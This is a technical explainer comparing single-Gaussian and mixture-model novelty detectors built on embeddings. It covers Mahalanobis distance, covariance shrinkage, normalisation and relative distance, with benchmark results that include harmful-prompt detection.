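A single Gaussian is enough when the ordinary embeddings form one cloud, or when the gaps between their clusters are small compared with the variation in the other directions. It fails when novel inputs fall into a wide gap between clusters. When embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, the quality of the covariance estimate and how developers prepare the embeddings often affect accuracy more than the number of components does.

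### The case for one component

A single Gaussian has fewer parameters than a mixture and takes less computation to score an input. It also needs neither a random start nor a choice of the number of components, so two developers with the same data get the same detector.

Embeddings can also look like a single cloud. For 10,000 safe prompts embedded in 1,024 dimensions, Ganguly and colleagues found that distances from the mean closely followed the pattern expected of a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, with most prompts in a thin shell. This does not rule out clusters, because points in separate clusters can also lie at similar distances from their overall mean. In the earlier example, with clusters at −5 and 5 and standard deviations of 1, those distances are about 5, give or take 1.

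### Two clusters and an empty middle

As described earlier, a single Gaussian fitted to those two clusters (mean 0, variance 26) has its peak where there are no data. The table compares its scores with those of a two-component mixture:

| Input | Novelty score, one Gaussian | Novelty score, two components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the empty middle) | 2.55 | 13.42 |
| 5 (the centre of a cluster) | 3.03 | 1.61 |
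| 8 (beyond a cluster) | 3.78 | 6.11 |

With a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs, the single Gaussian accepts everything from about −6.6 to 6.6. If novel inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the single Gaussian has an AUROC of 0.003, compared with 0.994 for the two-component mixture.

The same gap matters much less in many dimensions. Suppose the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, the clusters differ along only one of them, and every other direction has a variance of 1. Novel inputs vary like the members of a cluster but are centred on the midpoint. The other 1,023 directions add about 1,023 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45, which is much larger than the gap's average contribution of about 18. Even with exact parameters, the AUROC is 0.49 for one Gaussian and only 0.60 for the mixture. The cluster centres would have to be about 11 from the midpoint,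 instead of 5, for the mixture to reach 0.95.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two detectors can be. Take a mixture of $K$ components with a tied covariance, and rescale the coordinates so that this covariance is the identity matrix and the overall mean is 0. The component means $m_k$ then span at most $K-1$ directions. Write $x_S$ for the part of an input in those directions and $x_\perp$ for the rest. The covariance of the single Gaussian is the within-cluster covariance plus the covariance $B$ of the cluster means, so the two squared distances are

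$$s_1(x) = \lVert x_\perp\rVert^2 + x_S^\top (I+B)^{-1} x_S, \qquad s_K(x) = \lVert x_\perp\rVert^2 + \min_k \lVert x_S - m_k\rVert^2.$$

The first term is identical. With eight components in 1,024 dimensions, the detectors can disagree in at most seven directions.

### One component against eight

Ganguly and colleagues compared T3, their detector of harmful prompts, with baselines that included a plain Mahalanobis distance and a Gaussian mixture of eight components with a tied covariance. Both baselines used the same 1,024-dimensional text embeddings and trained on about 40,000 safe prompts. A third baseline scored each prompt by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts. The figures are AUROCs.

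| Benchmark | Mahalanobis | Eight components | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.6232 | 0.6249 | 0.8002 |
| Davidson | 0.6289 | 0.6297 | 0.7715 |
| HASOC | 0.6699 | 0.6723 | 0.8306 |
| HatEval | 0.7007 | 0.7027 | 0.8368 |
| OffensEval | 0.7256 | 0.7284 | 0.8034 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.6263 | 0.6297 | 0.8040 |
| AdvBench | 0.2719 | 0.2737 | 0.4249 |
| BeaverTails | 0.2517 | 0.2515 | 0.2212 |
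| HarmBench | 0.4145 | 0.4163 | 0.5595 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.5355 | 0.5377 | 0.6720 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.2241 | 0.2252 | 0.3786 |
| XSTest | 0.2294 | 0.2298 | 0.4499 |

Using eight components instead of one never changed the AUROC by more than 0.0034. Both detectors were poor, so the comparison shows only that the extra components didn't help here, not that a single Gaussian works well.

It doesn't show that the safe prompts form a single cloud either. Nearest neighbours did better on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, by 0.15 on average on the six toxicity tests. The safe prompts may therefore have local structure that eight components of the same shape could not fit. Alternatively, rescaling by the covariance may have made detection worse, since a nearest-neighbour detector doesn't rescale.

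Larger or more flexible mixtures have sometimes improved more on a single Gaussian. In tests by Chen and colleagues on language models' internal activations, such mixtures detected noticeably more unsafe responses than a single Gaussian.

### Early successes on pretrained features

The strongest early results for a single Gaussian came from modeling one class at a time. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in MVTec AD, which contains photographs of industrial products and materials in 15 categories. For each category, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of flawless items, using ImageNet-trained networks without further training. Their main result, an AUROC of 0.958, was the best on MVTec AD at the time.

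They also compared three types of covariance on the same features. These are the results for the best layer of one network, EfficientNet-B4:

| Covariance | Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | plain distance from the mean | 0.829 |
| Diagonal | each feature divided by its standard deviation | 0.851 |
| Full | Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 |

Accounting for correlations between features therefore improved the result by more than 0.11. The choice of layer relied on test results, but summing the distances from all nine layers avoids this choice and still gave 0.948 with full covariances and 0.795 with diagonal ones.

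*SSD* (2021) applies the Mahalanobis distance to embeddings learned without class labels. The network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of different images apart (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). *SSD* then groups the embeddings with k-means and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. With one cluster, the model is a single Gaussian.

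SSD also suggests why the covariance matters so much. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the directions in which ordinary embeddings varied most were the worst at separating the two. Plain distance gives those directions the most weight, whereas the Mahalanobis distance corrects for their larger variance.

Rippel and colleagues found the same pattern in industrial images, where the directions in which flawless items varied little were crucial for detecting defects. The variance in those directions is also the hardest to estimate.

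### Too few samples for the covariance

As noted earlier, a covariance estimated from too few points makes new ordinary inputs look too distant. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, we can calculate the size of this effect. If a developer estimates the covariance from $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the training points have an average squared distance of about $d$, but new ordinary inputs have an average of about

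$$\frac{d}{1-d/n}.$$

The errors also vary between directions, which adds noise to the scores. When novel inputs differ from ordinary ones by a shift in the mean, the gap between the two groups' scores, in standard deviations, is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. The table shows the effect on novel inputs that a detector with the exact covariance would identify with an AUROC of 0.95.

| Training points per dimension | Average squared distance, new inputs relative to training points | AUROC |
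|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.03 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.878 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.69 |

The T3 baselines had about 39 training points per dimension, so sampling error probably doesn't explain their poor results. Sampling error is a bigger problem for detectors that fit a separate covariance for each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and a ResNet-101 produces 2,048-dimensional embeddings, so each covariance is estimated from fewer than 2.5 points per dimension.

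Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this situation with 2,000 dimensions. With 5,000 training points, a novel input needed a Mahalanobis distance above 62 to stand out from new ordinary inputs. With 20,000 points, 50 was enough. These results are consistent with the formula above, which gives a distance of about 58 and 47, respectively, for a typical new ordinary input.

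Another simulation used two clusters of ordinary data and a shared covariance. With 2,000 training points in 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector did no better than chance. The local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the data are around an input and around its nearest neighbours, had an AUROC above 0.8. With 20,000 training points, the Mahalanobis detector came close to the local outlier factor.

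The robust covariance estimate behind the Elliptic Envelope made the problem worse by widening the gap between training points and new ordinary inputs, even with more than five points per dimension. On embeddings from real image networks, sharing one covariance between classes and using diagonal covariances each helped in some tests, but neither was best in all of them, and plain distance sometimes beat both.

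Sampling error can also make a detector look better than it is. In a separate test on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for plain distance. If they fitted the covariance to the same safe texts they scored, sampling error could account for much of this difference. In 1,024 dimensions, Gaussian data would then give an AUROC of about 0.96 even if toxic and safe texts had the same distribution.

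Estimating the covariance can also make a threshold taken from theory too low. Squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution if the data are exactly Gaussian and the parameters are exact, and Rippel and colleagues suggest taking the threshold from that distribution. For a 1% false-alarm rate in 1,024 dimensions, this gives a threshold of 1,132. But with a covariance estimated from 10,000 points, new ordinary inputs have an average squared distance of 1,141, so the detector would flag more than half of them. Setting the threshold on held-out scores avoids this problem.

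### Shrinking the covariance or dropping directions

Shrinkage pulls the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ towards a sphere with the same average variance:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has an estimated variance of 0.001. A deviation of 0.1 in that direction adds 10 to the squared distance. Setting $\rho = 0.1$ raises the variance to 0.101, so the same deviation adds only 0.1. A variance of 10 falls only to 9.1. Rippel and colleagues chose $\rho$ with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf, which minimises the expected squared error of the covariance estimate and needs only ordinary data.

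Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a constant $C$ to the diagonal of the covariance instead. They first standardise the features, so the average variance is 1 and adding $C$ ranks inputs exactly as shrinkage with $\rho = C/(1+C)$ does. They found that $C = 1$ worked well on every dataset, which corresponds to heavy shrinkage ($\rho = 0.5$). However, they compared values of $C$ by AUROC on test data, which a developer without novel examples cannot do.

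Their full method adds the Gaussian log-density to a nearest-neighbour score, because they found the Mahalanobis distance reliable only for novel inputs far from the training data. The nearest-neighbour score uses embeddings from the network's last hidden layer, while the Gaussian uses the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the combination averaged an AUROC of 0.911 on similar-looking novel images, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours alone, so the Gaussian added little there.

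A more drastic remedy is to drop the low-variance directions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, argue that a specific task uses only some of the directions in a large pretrained model's embeddings, and that dividing by the tiny variances of the unused ones amplifies noise. They use class means with a shared covariance and keep just enough directions to retain 95% or 99% of the variance, choosing between the two percentages with a rule based only on the training data.

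They tested three image encoders on four datasets, with similar and dissimilar novel images. Dropping directions improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 cases. The largest gains came with ImageNet and dissimilar novel images, where the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.08. On the other three datasets, it rose by about 0.01 at most. Switching from plain distance to the Mahalanobis distance usually helped much more. With one encoder on microscope images of tumour cells, the switch raised the AUROC for similar novel images from 0.600 to 0.881.

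This is compatible with the finding that low-variance directions reveal defects, because a direction can have low variance for different reasons. Deviations are informative if the variance is low because every flawless item looks the same in that respect, but they may be noise if it is low because the task doesn't use that direction. If held-out ordinary inputs deviate much more than the training points in the low-variance directions, the estimated variances are too small, and the developer should shrink the covariance or drop those directions.

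A few outlying training points cause the opposite error by making a variance too large. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* that the Mahalanobis distance then becomes less sensitive to novel inputs in the same direction. They reduce the covariance along the direction of each new input, but only within the low-variance directions, to preserve the main structure of the ordinary data. Their method beat earlier ones in most of their tests on CIFAR and ImageNet networks, but it has to adjust the covariance for every input.

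### Normalising the embeddings

When the length of embeddings varies a great deal between ordinary inputs, a shared covariance can fit each class poorly. Suppose one class is centred on (10, 0) and another on (0, 10), each with a standard deviation of 2 along the direction from the origin and 1 across it. The variances are then 4 and 1 in the first class and 1 and 4 in the second, so the shared covariance has a variance of 2.5 in both directions. A novel input at (10, 3) is three standard deviations to the side of the first class, but its squared distance under the shared covariance is only 9/2.5 = 3.6, compared with an average of 2 for ordinary inputs.

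Dividing every embedding by its length removes variation along the direction from the origin. The squared distance of the novel input then rises to about 17, while the average for ordinary inputs stays at 2. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) credit this step to Müller and Hein, who call their method Mahalanobis++.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how often normalisation helps. Their benchmark compared 22 scores on classifiers for four small-image datasets, using VGG-13, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer. They ranked the scores by a measure that takes the classifier's mistakes into account. Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but rarely brought the distance into the leading group. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the unnormalised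 version was best in 6%.

### Subtracting a background Gaussian

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance to the nearest class, with a shared covariance, minus the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. In the earlier notation, this is $s_K(x) - s_1(x)$. The term $\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$ cancels, so the difference depends only on the directions in which the class means differ.

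In the 1,024-dimensional example with two clusters, this removes the noise from the other 1,023 directions and raises the AUROC from 0.60 to above 0.999. However, novel inputs that differ from ordinary ones only in those directions can no longer be detected.

In practice the gain has outweighed the loss. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) reports the AUROCs below for standard image benchmarks. "Near" novel images resemble the ordinary ones, and "far" ones do not. The PCA column gives results for the Mahalanobis distance after principal component analysis.

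| Ordinary data | Novel images | Mahalanobis | With PCA | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.587 | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.694 | 0.804 | 0.829 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 0.619 | 0.735 | 0.826 | 0.816 |
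| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 0.747 | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | near | 0.554 | 0.538 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | far | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.864 | 0.902 |

The plain Mahalanobis detector uses one Gaussian per class, which gives it 1,000 components on ImageNet, where it was hardly better than chance at detecting novel images close to the training data. Subtracting the distance to a single background Gaussian, which gives the relative distance, raised its AUROC by more than 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where the ten class means span at most nine directions, the relative distance did better than the plain distance on both kinds of novel image. PCA helped a lot on CIFAR-100 and the smaller ImageNet set but hurt on the full ImageNet set, possibly because 512 directions are too few to separate 1,000 classes.

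Nearest neighbours and the relative distance perform similarly overall. Nearest neighbours did better on far images in three of the four datasets, while the relative distance did clearly better on near images for the full ImageNet. Nearest neighbours need no class labels or covariance, but they require storing and searching the training embeddings.

### How the network's training matters

Training a classifier for a long time can produce neural collapse, in which each class's embeddings converge towards their mean and the class means become equally far apart. This differs from the feature collapse described earlier, where novel inputs get nearly the same embeddings as ordinary ones.

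Neural collapse is the worst case for a single Gaussian. With ten equally common classes, each fully collapsed to its mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 at every class mean, 4 halfway between two means, and 0 at the centre of them all. Any blend of classes therefore gets a lower novelty score than a member of one class. Embeddings from a classifier are more likely to need several components than embeddings from a network trained without labels.

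Collapse can provide extra information to a detector that has a Gaussian for each class. Kim and Yoon observe that an ordinary input is close to one class and far from all the others, whereas a novel input's distances are more even. They add the variance of these distances to the score, and the resulting method outperformed earlier Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Evidence conflicts on whether tighter clusters help detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without a penalty that pulls embeddings towards their class centres. The penalty improved classification but lowered a Mahalanobis-based detector's average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved detection.

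Ray's difference is small, and the detector was not a pure novelty detector, because its last stage was a small network trained partly on SVHN images as examples of novelty. The test data included other SVHN images, so the detector's lead over nearest neighbours, which had an AUROC of 0.897, does not come from a fair comparison.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best kind of score depends on the degree of collapse. On the strongly collapsed VGG-13 embeddings, scores that compare an input with class means or decision boundaries did best on dissimilar images. Scores based on how badly a few main directions reconstruct the input were more competitive on the less collapsed transformer embeddings. Removing low-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on VGG-13, but it still did not rank among the best scores.

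They then used eight measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network, without any novel examples from that network. For a ResNet-18, the best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available score. On ImageNet networks, though, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so the predictions seem to work only between closely related networks.

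### Deciding whether to add components

A developer with only ordinary data can start with one Gaussian and make every further component earn its place:

1. **Fit one Gaussian.** Set aside some ordinary inputs. Normalise or standardise the embeddings of the rest and fit a Gaussian with shrinkage.

2. **Check the covariance.** Compare the average squared distance of the held-out inputs with that of the training points. If it is much larger, collect more data, increase the shrinkage or reduce the dimensions. Extra full-covariance components would split the same data into smaller groups and make the problem worse.

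3. **Look for clusters.** Fit mixtures with two, four and eight components and a tied covariance, each from several starts, and compare their log-likelihoods on the held-out inputs. For the clusters at −5 and 5, the second component raises the average log-likelihood by 0.94 per input. If no mixture improves on the single Gaussian, try separate diagonal covariances before giving up on clusters.

4. **Test the gaps.** A higher likelihood does not guarantee better detection. In the 1,024-dimensional example the gain is also 0.94, yet the AUROC reaches only 0.60. To test a gap directly, take held-out inputs, subtract the mean of their own cluster and add the midpoint between two cluster means. This moves realistic variation into the gap. If the mixture flags many more of these artificial inputs than the single Gaussian does at the same false-alarm rate, the extra components are useful. If neither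 flags many, try the relative distance.

5. **Compare with nearest neighbours.** Score a sample of recent inputs with both methods and inspect those that they rank very differently. If nearest neighbours pick out clearly unfamiliar inputs that the Gaussian accepts, as may have happened with the toxic texts, a few more components with the same covariance are unlikely to help. The developer can then use nearest neighbours, or try a mixture with many more components.

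If the extra components fail both the likelihood test and the gap test, the single Gaussian is the better choice because it takes less compute to run and has fewer settings to get wrong.
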